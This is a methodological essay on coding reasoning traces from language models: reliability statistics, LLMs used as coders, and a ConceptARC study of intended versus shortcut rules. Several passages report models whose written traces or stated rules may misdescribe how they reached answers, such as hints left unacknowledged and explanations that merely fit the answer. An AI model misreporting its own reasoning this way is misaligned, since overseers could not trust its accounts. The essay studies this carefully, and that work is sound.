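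The trace for the recycling argument shows why. The model wrote that burning plastic at home is bad for health and the environment. It also wrote that in logic, if P is true then "P or Q" is true, and then decided that the conclusion didn't follow. One coder called this everyday reasoning and the other called it mixed. They may well have noticed the same things and differed only on how much logic makes a trace mixed.

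The coders had also marked whether each trace explicitly contained logical wording, everyday wording or uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the labels from these marks by a fixed rule, so that a trace with only logical wording was labelled formal and one with both logical and everyday wording was labelled a conflict. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the first model's traces contain clear signals that coders had combined differently, while the second model's signals are ambiguous. This conclusion is tentative, because with 34 traces each the kappas are uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction. The new labels also measure something slightly different, since they record only whether certain kinds of wording occur.

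The highest agreement figures come from much smaller units. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divide traces into steps of a sentence or less. For example, they split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into two steps. Coders give each step one of eight roles, such as planning, reasoning, restating or reflecting. They then link steps and label each link with one of 14 types, such as a premise and its result, or a plan and the step that carries it out. Four of the researchers coded 31 traces, with two working independently on each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89 for roles and 0.92 for links.

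*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) codes traces in which models write new programs or fix faulty ones. It cuts the traces at blank lines, splits very long pieces at words such as "Now" and "Wait," and uses six codes for the kind of work in each segment. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) codes short spans of mathematical reasoning by operation, such as recalling a formula, deducing, or doing arithmetic.

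| What the coders judged | Number of codes | Units coded | Coders per unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of a whole trace, reasoning model | 4 | 34 | 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.29, then 0.48 |
| Style of a whole trace, other model | 4 | 34 | 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.15, then 0.19 |
| Operation in a span | 8 | 84 | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 |
| Work in a programming segment, first check | 6 | 92 | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.79 |
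| Work in a programming segment, main sample | 6 | 3,943 | 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.57 |
| Role of a step | 8 | 1,657 | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.89 |
| Link between two steps | 15, counting "no link" | 122,630 pairs | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.92 |

The studies differ in too many other ways to show that smaller units produce better agreement. Smaller units might help, because a single step usually does one thing. A long trace can contain both formal and everyday reasoning, so a single label forces the coder to weigh one against the other. But Lee and colleagues also had one researcher cut all the traces into steps beforehand, so their coders couldn't disagree about boundaries. All four of those coders were co-authors, compared with three of Jeong and colleagues' seven.

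Coders can also disagree because categories overlap. Jeong and colleagues distinguish algebraic manipulation (x + y = 10, so y = 10 − x) from deduction (x is an integer greater than 3, so x is at least 4), and a span that does both could take either code. In Lee and colleagues' study, the most common dispute about a step's role was between reasoning and some other role. For example, one step was a proposal to work out a point's coordinates with the midpoint formula, which one coder labeled reasoning and the other planning.

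The alpha of 0.92 for links means that the coders matched on roughly nine links in ten. Their agreement that most of the 122,630 pairs had no link does not inflate the figure, because the correction for chance works well here. Steps in these graphs have between one and two incoming links on average, so only two or three percent of pairs are linked. When a code is that rare, alpha is close to the share of one coder's links that the other coder also drew.

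Comparing figures within one study is safer than comparing them across studies, and Huang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They developed their codes on 48 traces. Three people then coded 92 segments from eight new traces and all agreed on 70, for a kappa of 0.79. After discussing the disagreements and sharpening the rules, two of the three coded the main sample, and kappa fell to 0.57. They agreed on 2,703 of 3,943 segments, or 69 percent.

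The drop is too large to be explained by which 92 segments happened to be chosen. Assuming two coders agreed on each of the 22 disputed segments, the 95 percent interval around 0.79 is about 0.71 to 0.87, though the true interval is wider because segments from the same trace resemble one another. More likely, the first sample was easier to code. Its traces averaged about 12 segments, compared with 38 in the main sample, and shorter traces probably contain fewer reversals and half-finished ideas. Many studies stop after the first check, which here would have meant reporting 0.79 for much less consistent coding.

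A kappa of 0.57 is still good enough for some of the conclusions. Verification made up 34 percent of segments when models wrote new programs and 5 percent when they fixed faulty ones, a gap that ordinary disagreement between coders is unlikely to explain. The difference in the share of segments spent choosing a plan, 43 percent in one task and 37 percent in the other, is much less certain.

### Language models as coders

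People can't code hundreds of thousands of sentences, so most large studies use a language model as the coder and test it on a sample that people have coded. Li and colleagues had people code 7,067 sentences, 1.7 percent of their data. GPT-5's kappa against these human codes was 0.83, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, did almost exactly as well. The sample came from only nine of the 100 problems, so kappa could be lower on other kinds of problem.

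Written instructions help models much as they help people. In the earlier study of SAT questions, GPT-4.1 matched the human codes for 44 percent of paragraphs with only a short prompt, and for 74 percent with the guidebook added. With the guidebook and examples, it matched 68 percent of all sentences, but 81 percent (kappa 0.76) in the 30 percent of the data set aside for testing. If both figures are right, it matched only about 63 percent of the remaining sentences. A random split would hardly ever produce such a gap, and the study doesn't explain it.

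That study prints the full table of matches and mismatches for the test sentences, so readers can see how using GPT-4.1's labels would have changed the results. The human coders labeled 26 percent of these sentences Analyze, 22 percent Implement and 20 percent Verify. GPT-4.1 labeled 18 percent Analyze, 18 percent Implement and 28 percent Verify. A researcher who relied on the humans would report that the model under study most often analyzes, and one who relied on GPT-4.1 would report that it most often checks, even though a kappa of 0.76 would pass several of the usual cut-offs. Many of the mismatches are sentences that the humans coded as Analyze and GPT-4.1 as Verify. Sentences such as "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" may account for some of them.

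A coder with lower agreement can give more accurate totals. BERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on the other 70 percent of the human codes, reached a kappa of 0.67. But it labeled 19 percent of sentences Verify, compared with 18 percent for the humans in BERT's table. Its mistakes mostly canceled out, while GPT-4.1's were in one direction. For a study of how often a model checks its work, the direction of the mistakes matters more than the kappa.

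Checks of this kind also need a fair human benchmark. Jeong and colleagues compared GPT-5 with the code that most of their three coders had chosen for each span. GPT-5 matched it on 64 of 84 spans, with a kappa of 0.72, higher than the 0.67 among the humans. This doesn't make GPT-5 the better coder, because a majority of three people removes many individual slips and so is easier to match than a single person. A fair comparison would also test each human against a majority of other humans, which takes more than three coders per span.

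In Lee and colleagues' study, the best model reached an alpha of 0.82 against the human codes for roles, which describe what each step does. This was close to the 0.89 between humans. For links, which connect a step to the earlier steps it depends on, the best model reached 0.68, far below the 0.92 between humans.

#### Correcting a model's draft

Lee and colleagues also tested the codes by having a person review 30 traces that the models had already coded and correct any codes that seemed wrong. They then measured how well the models' codes matched the corrected ones using the F statistic, which ignores pairs that neither the models nor the person linked.

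| | Against independent human codes | Against a human's corrections of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Links | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The figures in the right-hand column are higher mainly because the person started from the model's codes. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, with an obvious code for 80 of them and two equally defensible codes for each of the other 20. Someone coding from scratch would match the model on the 80 and, by luck, on about 10 of the rest, for 90 percent agreement. Someone correcting the same model's codes would have no reason to change any of the 20, so agreement would be 100 percent.

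A person correcting a draft can also easily miss what the model left out. A wrong label is visible on the page, but to notice a missing link the person has to look back through all the earlier steps. This may be why the figure for links rose so much more than the one for roles. The two tests used different traces, and only one person did the correcting, so some of the rise could have other causes.

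Lee and colleagues rightly describe the second test as a judgment of whether the codes are acceptable, and say that coding from scratch would probably give lower agreement. A score of 0.91 means that one person, looking at the model's codes, found few that were clearly wrong. Editing drafts is a sensible way to improve a dataset, but measuring agreement requires a sample that people coded before seeing the model's codes.

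#### Changing the coder

When programs do the coding, it is practical for researchers to code everything twice. To study what happens to errors in a trace, Lee and colleagues had two models code DeepSeek-R1's traces on competition mathematics problems. Their main coder, from Google's Gemini family, classified 89 percent of erroneous steps as playing no part in any answer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classified 90 percent that way. The finding that most errors do not contribute to an answer therefore held with both coders.

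The sizes of the smaller categories depended on which model did the coding. Gemini coded 4 percent of errors as feeding into an answer that was nevertheless correct and 7 percent as feeding into a wrong one, while GPT-5.1 coded 9 percent and 1 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to GPT-5.1 missing more links. A researcher studying how often mistakes lead to wrong answers would reach quite different conclusions with the two coders.

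Practical problems can also bring in a second coder. The more capable Gemini model repeatedly failed to return codes for 289 of the 1,260 traces, so Lee and colleagues had a smaller one code those traces in full. If long traces or traces from certain models failed more often, some differences between groups of traces will come from the change of coder, as they would if one person coded the strong students and another coded the weak ones.

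### How traces differ from protocols of people

The most obvious difference is length. DeepSeek-R1's responses average 9,250 tokens per problem in Li and colleagues' data, and QwQ-32B averages 456 steps on a competition problem in Lee and colleagues' data. A person coding such traces has to limit either their number or their length. Huang and colleagues left out traces of more than 3,000 tokens to keep the work manageable. Qwen3-32B's typical trace was longer than that on two of their three sets of tasks, so most of its traces there were probably too long to be eligible, and the published shares of planning and checking come from the shorter ones.

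Long traces also make it harder to tell what a coded step contributed. Huang and colleagues had a model write each program from only the first half of its stored trace. The results were slightly worse in most comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Some of the checking in the second half may have made no difference to the program, but a count of Verification segments would still include it.

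Traces are easier to divide than speech because they come with punctuation and paragraph breaks. But they have no recording, so a coder can't hear a pause or a doubtful tone, and the codes depend heavily on wording. Jeong and colleagues trained a simple program to guess a span's code from its words alone. Given one span with a particular code and one without it, the program ranked them correctly about 85 percent of the time for one model, where guessing would give 50 percent. Using only the spans' positions in the trace gave 72 percent.

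Researchers can make up for some of this by looking at a model's internal activity, which they can't do with a student's transcript. Jeong and colleagues recorded the numbers that the same model computed while processing each span, and a program that used them ranked the pairs correctly 94 percent of the time. So the codes match something in the model beyond the choice of words. But a span coded as deduction may not be where a deduction took place. Jeong and colleagues say that their categories describe the text, not everything the model computes.

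Coded links between steps did less well in a similar test. Lee and colleagues used an existing method that blocks a model's access to one step at a time and measures how much the later steps change. These measurements predicted the coded links no better than a rule that picks the nearest earlier steps. When a trace reads "as we found above," the coded link to the earlier step correctly describes the text, but that step may not be what influenced the model most.

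A student can come to the cocoa item fresh only once, but a model with no memory of earlier runs can also solve the same item many times. It may take a different route each time because its choice of words is partly random. Huang and colleagues ran every task five times. On one set of programming tasks, Qwen3-32B solved 69.5 percent on average with a trace and 68.1 percent without, yet in one of the five runs it did worse with a trace. The steps in a trace may vary at least as much. But the coded samples in these studies generally contain one trace per model and task, so readers can't tell whether a model usually checks its work on an item or happened to do so once.

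Twenty traces from one model on one item give a good estimate of how often that model checks its work on that item, but they should not be counted as twenty students, and they give little information about other items. Lee and colleagues instead set their models to always choose the most probable next word. This removes most of the variation between runs, but each trace then shows only one of the routes a model might take.

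The choice of which traces to keep also limits what the codes can show. Jeong and colleagues kept only traces that led to correct answers. This suited their question, but their codes don't cover how a model behaves when it is failing.

Finally, the researcher may not have the trace at all. Li and colleagues could code only the final responses of several commercial models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, whose visible text averaged 1,027 tokens. Less than 1 percent of that text was exploring and 5 percent was verifying, similar to the shares for models that answer directly. These percentages describe how o3-mini presents a solution and leave out any exploring it did beforehand.

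Some developers have shown users a summary instead of the full trace. A summary is closer to a student's report of having set up an equation and solved it. It can leave out false starts, repeated checks and a "no, wait," so a coder would find a more orderly process than the one in the full trace. Developers can change what they show at any time, so a study should state whether it coded full traces, summaries or final answers, and when it collected them.

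## From coded traces to the claim that a model solves items as intended

A benchmark is a standard set of test items for comparing language models. When a model scores well on one, people often conclude that it has the ability the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. Codes can support that conclusion by showing how the model reached its answers, but only if five premises hold:

1. The coded text reflects the process that produced the answer.
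2. The codes separate the intended process from unintended ones.
3. Coders apply the codes reliably.
4. The coded items and runs represent the benchmark.
5. The result survives other defensible ways of coding.

If one of these premises fails, the codes no longer support the conclusion, although it may still be true. The opposite claim, that a model gets right answers in an unintended way, depends on the same premises.

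*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) illustrates what each premise involves. It contains ten visual puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside." Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the single rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With three test grids per puzzle, there are 480 test cases.

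Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the puzzles to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the main comparison, the models received each grid as rows of digits, one digit per color, and could run Python programs. They had to return the finished grid and state the rule in plain words, and coders judged these stated rules rather than the reasoning traces.

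In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule was almost exactly that, and the coders marked it correct-intended. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for the color, and remove the first two. This works on every example pair but doesn't depend on which objects are at the top and bottom, so the coders marked it correct-unintended. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit every example, so the coders marked it incorrect.

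The table covers only the answers with the right final grid. The human figures come from participants in the 2023 study.

| | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 363 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 290 | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 264 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | about 3,000 | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

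About 27 percent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that judging by accuracy alone can substantially overestimate how much models reason with humanlike abstractions.

### From the stated rule to the process

Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the accompanying grid. It did in 98 percent of o3's answers, 94.5 percent of Gemini's and 92 percent of Claude's, which they take as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

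But a rule can match a grid without having produced it. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colors that appear least often and return the one with the second-lowest digit, which happened to give the right answer. If Claude had done this but written "return the middle color," the written rule would still have matched the grid, and the coders would have marked it correct-intended. Whenever an unintended rule gives the right answer, the intended rule gives the same grid, so the match can't show which rule the model used.

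*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two properties of a reasoning trace. A trace is sufficient if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A trace can appear sufficient even though the model takes its answer directly from the question. The match between rules and grids is evidence only of sufficiency.

Wrong answers are more informative. The published percentages imply that 61 of o3's 117 wrong answers came with a correct-unintended rule. No more than about nine of o3's rules failed to match their grids, so most of these 61 grids must have matched what the unintended rule would produce. That would be a strange coincidence if o3 had reached the grids some other way, so the rule and the grid probably came from the same reasoning, at least in these cases.

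Other researchers have tested this premise on reasoning traces, often by altering the question or the trace. One method is to add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a trace that reflects the process should mention it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints only 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests, in which reasoning models were more faithful than other models and results varied by model and task.

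Another method is to plant a mistake in the trace itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the mistake led to a wrong answer 4 percent of the time on grade-school arithmetic, 22 percent on multiple-choice exam questions and 41 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The mistakes planted in the arithmetic traces were of a different kind from the others, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because when numbers were altered in harder arithmetic problems, the mistake carried through 64.5 percent of the time.

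They conclude that a trace constrains the answer when the task is hard for the model, but plays little part in producing it when the task is easy. The claim about easy tasks is less secure, because a student who found a forged line in their own working might also ignore it and carry on correctly, even if they had relied on the original working. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that tests of faithfulness have to allow for models giving different answers on different runs, so one changed answer proves little.

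Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, left the traces unedited. They had the model finish the solution 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step matters if it makes this figure jump. In one geometry solution, the model raised the possibility of an earlier mistake in two similar steps. The first changed nothing, but the second uncovered a sign error and increased the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

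Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps from the text alone. Off-the-shelf models did poorly. On solutions that ended in a wrong answer, models they trained for this reached about half of the best score that measurement noise allows. On correct solutions, those models reached only 10 to 20 percent of it. This is a problem for claims that a model solves items as intended, because those claims concern correct solutions.

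However, a step can be unimportant in this sense and still be part of the solution. If a model would divide 60 by 4 in every continuation, writing the division down doesn't change the odds, but the answer still depends on it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this. Their result is a strong reason not to look for a decisive moment in a trace, but a weaker reason not to infer the model's method from it. The result also comes from small models solving mathematics problems.

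The best evidence that models' explanations are faithful comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Across the 18 models tested, the explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of the wrong predictions. Explanations from different models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so the benefit doesn't come only from reading a plausible explanation. The results also held for reasoning traces. But in 5 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

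Researchers could use the same idea to distinguish a rule that merely matches an answer from one that describes how the model reached it. In the middle-color puzzle, they could give Claude a new row in which the middle color doesn't have the second-lowest digit. If Claude returns the color its stated rule picks, it is probably following that rule or an equivalent one. If it returns the middle color, the stated rule misdescribed its process, even though the rule matched the first grid. Claude may find a new rule on each run, so they would have to repeat the test many times. Beger and colleagues didn't run such a test, so their first premise is plausible but not established.

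### Telling intended rules from unintended ones

The coders could compare each rule with the puzzle designers' own, which removed some of the guesswork, but they still had to decide how far a rule could depart from the designer's wording. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues present this as a substitute for the idea of containment. But for a closed shape, being outside is much the same as being connected to the edge, and a programmer might well define it that way. Gemini's rule and containment do give different results on some grids. In a magenta block several cells thick, the middle cells touch no black, so Gemini's rule would leave them magenta.

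Plain-language rules are often ambiguous or inconsistent. *ARCANA* (2026) avoids this by having a model write each rule as a program and running it on the example pairs. This would make it almost mechanical to tell correct rules from incorrect ones, but it wouldn't help tell intended rules from unintended ones, because both fit the examples.

More test grids don't always help either, because a new grid is useful only if the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers on it. In one puzzle, the answer depends on which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom. Claude instead chose the color with the fewest cells for the size of its bounding box. Beger and colleagues note that this works on the examples and would also work on the puzzle's other test grids, so even a perfect score on the puzzle wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

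In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and used it to build 1,600 new ones with ten test grids each. The most accurate model they tested completed 63 percent of the grids, but no model completed all ten on more than 24 percent of the puzzles. If a model either had the right rule for a puzzle or didn't, and never made slips, the two figures would be the same. The gap could come from rules that work only some of the time or from errors in writing out the grids, and the scores can't distinguish between the two.

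Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles clustered in the models' internal activity mainly by what the solver has to do to the objects, such as recoloring, removing or moving them, rather than by concepts such as "inside and outside." A model could therefore organize the puzzles differently from their designers and still solve them with sensible general rules, and a coding scheme with only "intended" and "unintended" can't record this.

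Even so, o3's accuracy differed sharply between the codes. Its grid was right in 264 of 275 cases (96 percent) when it gave a correct-intended rule, but in only 76 of 137 (55 percent) when it gave a correct-unintended one. Both kinds of rule fit the examples, so the most likely explanation is that many unintended rules failed on the test grid. This is good evidence for the second premise if the coders judged each rule without knowing whether the grid was right.

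### Coders and their errors

To measure agreement, four people independently coded 192 rules, one from each model and one from a person for each of 48 test cases. Pairs of coders agreed on 84.8 percent of rules on average, and the mean kappa was 0.70, which meets some of the usual cut-offs but not others. For the main results, one team member coded each rule and another reviewed the code. The reviewer could see the first coder's judgment, so only the independent sample measures agreement.

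Ordinary disagreement between coders is unlikely to explain the gap between o3 and people. Among people's classifiable rules, 9 percent were coded as unintended or incorrect, compared with 27 percent for o3. If o3's true figure were also 9 percent, the coders would have had to mislabel about a fifth of its intended rules while making no mistakes with people's.

An error that lopsided could happen only if the coders treated the two sources differently. They might have, because models' rules often mention cells, indexes and numerical values, and a coder who can tell that a machine wrote a rule may read it less charitably. Rewriting every rule in the same style before coding would hide the source, but it could also remove evidence, since reliance on digits is one of the things that make a rule unintended. A more practical check is to report agreement separately for people's and models' rules.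 If the coders agree much less about the models' rules, the 27 percent figure for models is less trustworthy than the 7 percent figure for people.

Agreement between human coders doesn't show that a program codes accurately. Jia and Mu had a language model sort continuations into those that silently ignored the planted mistake, those that openly corrected it and those that followed it to a wrong answer. Two people who coded 500 of the continuations reached a kappa of 0.93, but the program matched their agreed codes in only 76 percent of cases. Among continuations that hadn't ended in a wrong answer, the share the program labeled "ignored" ranged from 4 to 89 percent across four versions of its instructions.

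Jia and Mu therefore rest their claims on whether the mistake carried through to a wrong answer, which was sensible. The two people agreed on this every time, and the program matched them in 96 percent of cases, largely because anyone can check whether a final answer is wrong. The unreliable distinction required judging how the model had recovered, and a claim about intended processes needs judgments of that kind.

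### Items and runs

Beger and colleagues coded all 480 test cases, so they didn't have to assume that a sample represented the benchmark, but they coded only one run per case in each setting. To see how much this mattered, they ran each model three times on 48 test cases, with digits and without Python. The overall rates were stable. For o3, 60 percent of the rules were correct-intended, with a 95 percent interval of 55 to 65 percent. But only 54 to 56 percent of individual cases kept the same code in all three runs.

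Some of that instability probably comes from the coders, who agreed on only 85 percent of rules even when the text was identical. If a model had stated the same rule three times and three coders had judged it separately, all three codes would have matched in only about 77 percent of cases. The models did change their rules from run to run, but the 54 percent figure overstates how much.

The stable rates support a statement such as "o3 gives an intended rule about 60 percent of the time," but not "o3 solves this puzzle as intended" when someone has read only one answer to it. The 48 cases come from only 16 puzzles, and the three test grids of each puzzle share the same examples, so the cases are less varied than 48 separate puzzles would be.

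A study that codes only a few concepts can report a share of unintended rules far from the average, depending on which concepts it includes. With digits, unintended rules averaged 30 percent of the rules that fit the examples, but they made up 71 percent in the group about which object is on top in three dimensions.

The puzzles have also been public since 2023, and Mondorf and colleagues point out that recent models may have trained on them. A model that remembers a puzzle could give the right grid, and perhaps the intended rule, without working anything out. Newly written puzzles avoid this problem. Beger and colleagues say they haven't tested models released since the three in their study, so the 27 percent figure for o3 may not hold for its successors.

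### Other ways of coding the same answers

Young's main experiment shows how much a result can depend on the coding method. He took 10,276 traces in which a model had switched to a hinted wrong answer and measured how often the model acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases gave 74.4 percent. Having a panel of three language models code the traces that the search had missed raised this to 82.6 percent, while a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7 percent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models with the panel and seventh with the single judge.

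The methods gave different results partly because they measured different things. The search looked for any mention of the hint, while the single judge had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, kappa between the panel method and the judge was only 0.06. In 883 of these traces the panel method found an acknowledgment and the judge did not, and the reverse happened twice. We can't tell from these figures which method is right. Young recommends that researchers report the range across several methods and publish the full instructions they gave to any model that did the coding.

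In the ConceptARC study, the most important choice is how to treat the people's rules that nobody could classify. The 7 percent figure for people is a share of all their right answers, including the 19 percent whose rules were missing or too unclear to judge, so in effect it counts none of those as unintended. o3 had no unclassified rules among its right answers, so its figures change only with the definition of "unintended".

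| What counts against the solver | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended and incorrect rules, out of all right answers | 27% | 7% |
| The same, leaving out unclassified rules | 27% | 9% |
| Unintended rules only, leaving out unclassified rules | 21% | 4% |
| Unintended and incorrect rules, plus half of the unclassified ones | 27% | 17% |
| Unintended and incorrect rules, plus all of the unclassified ones | 27% | 26% |

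If every unclassified rule had been unintended, the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 1, and Claude, at 19 percent, would look better than people. That assumption is extreme, because participants had to write an explanation after each puzzle they solved, and an unclear one often means only that someone was in a hurry. The second row is a better estimate, and the gap remains large unless well over half of the unclassified rules were unintended. Elsewhere in the study, Beger and colleagues break down the human rules by type, and those counts imply 10 percent instead of 9, which makes little difference.

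### Comparing models with people

The remaining problem with the comparison is that people saw colored images, while the models in the main comparison saw digits. People couldn't sort colored squares by digit, so some of the models' shortcuts weren't available to them.

Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take the same shortcuts, and say that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers have used scores on these digit grids to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions. This is a good reply to those researchers, because o3's unintended rules are evidence against their claim however people would perform on digits. But it doesn't support the claim that people rely on the intended concepts more than models do, because some of the difference may come from the digits.

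They also gave the models images. With Python available, o3 got 29 percent of the test cases right, and 30 percent of those 140 correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. So images didn't bring o3's rules closer to people's. But the models often ran image-processing programs, which can turn a picture back into numbers, and these 140 cases may not be typical of the whole set. Without Python, o3 at the same effort setting got 27 right, too few to compare.

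A preliminary experiment suggests that the digits matter. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&" in ARC-AGI-1, the older puzzle collection on which ConceptARC builds. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, scored 77 and 81 percent in two runs with digits, but 63 and 67 percent with symbols. They suspect that models have become too used to the digit format in training and may be using numerical shortcuts. Symbols might also just be harder for a model to process in long grids. Coding the rules that models state when given symbols would help to settle this, since a model without digits to sort should state fewer rules about sorting them.

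The models' rules and people's rules were also collected under different conditions. Models had to state a rule with every answer, right or wrong. Moskvichev and colleagues asked people for an explanation only after a correct solution, and excluded 55 of 482 participants for giving empty or nonsensical ones. People therefore reported their rules after the fact, and the sample leaves out some of the people who explained themselves worst. The first premise must hold for the human rules as well, and nobody has checked whether it does.

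A fairer comparison would give people and models the same grids in the same symbols, ask both to state a rule with every answer, and include new grids on which the intended rule and the likely shortcuts lead to different answers.

### What a study should report

An accuracy score and a kappa address only the third premise. Coded traces or stated rules count as response-process evidence only if the study reports something for each premise.

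| Premise | What the researcher should report |
|---|---|
| The text reflects the process | Whether the coders read full traces, summaries or stated rules, and the result of at least one test that could have shown the text to be misleading, such as predicting answers to new items |
| The codes separate processes | The intended process, written down before coding, with borderline cases, and how often each code goes with a right answer on items where a shortcut would fail |
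| Coders are reliable | Agreement before discussion, separately for each model and for people, with the full table of matches and mismatches, and what the coders knew about the source and the score |
| Items and runs are representative | How the researcher chose the items, how many runs each one had, how often its code changed between runs, and whether the items were public before the model's training |
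| The result is robust | The result under each defensible definition and treatment of unclassified answers, with all the denominators |

If a program did the coding, the report also needs to give the program's exact version, its full instructions, and how closely its codes matched those of people who coded a sample first.

Beger and colleagues supply a good part of this. They describe the categories with examples, report agreement figures and repeated runs, and have published their rules and codes so that others can redo the coding. The most valuable addition would be new grids on which the stated rule and the intended rule lead to different answers, because these would test the first two premises together without needing a coder to judge the result. Until someone runs that test, the study measures how often a model states the intended rule, and the claim about which rule it uses remains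 an inference.
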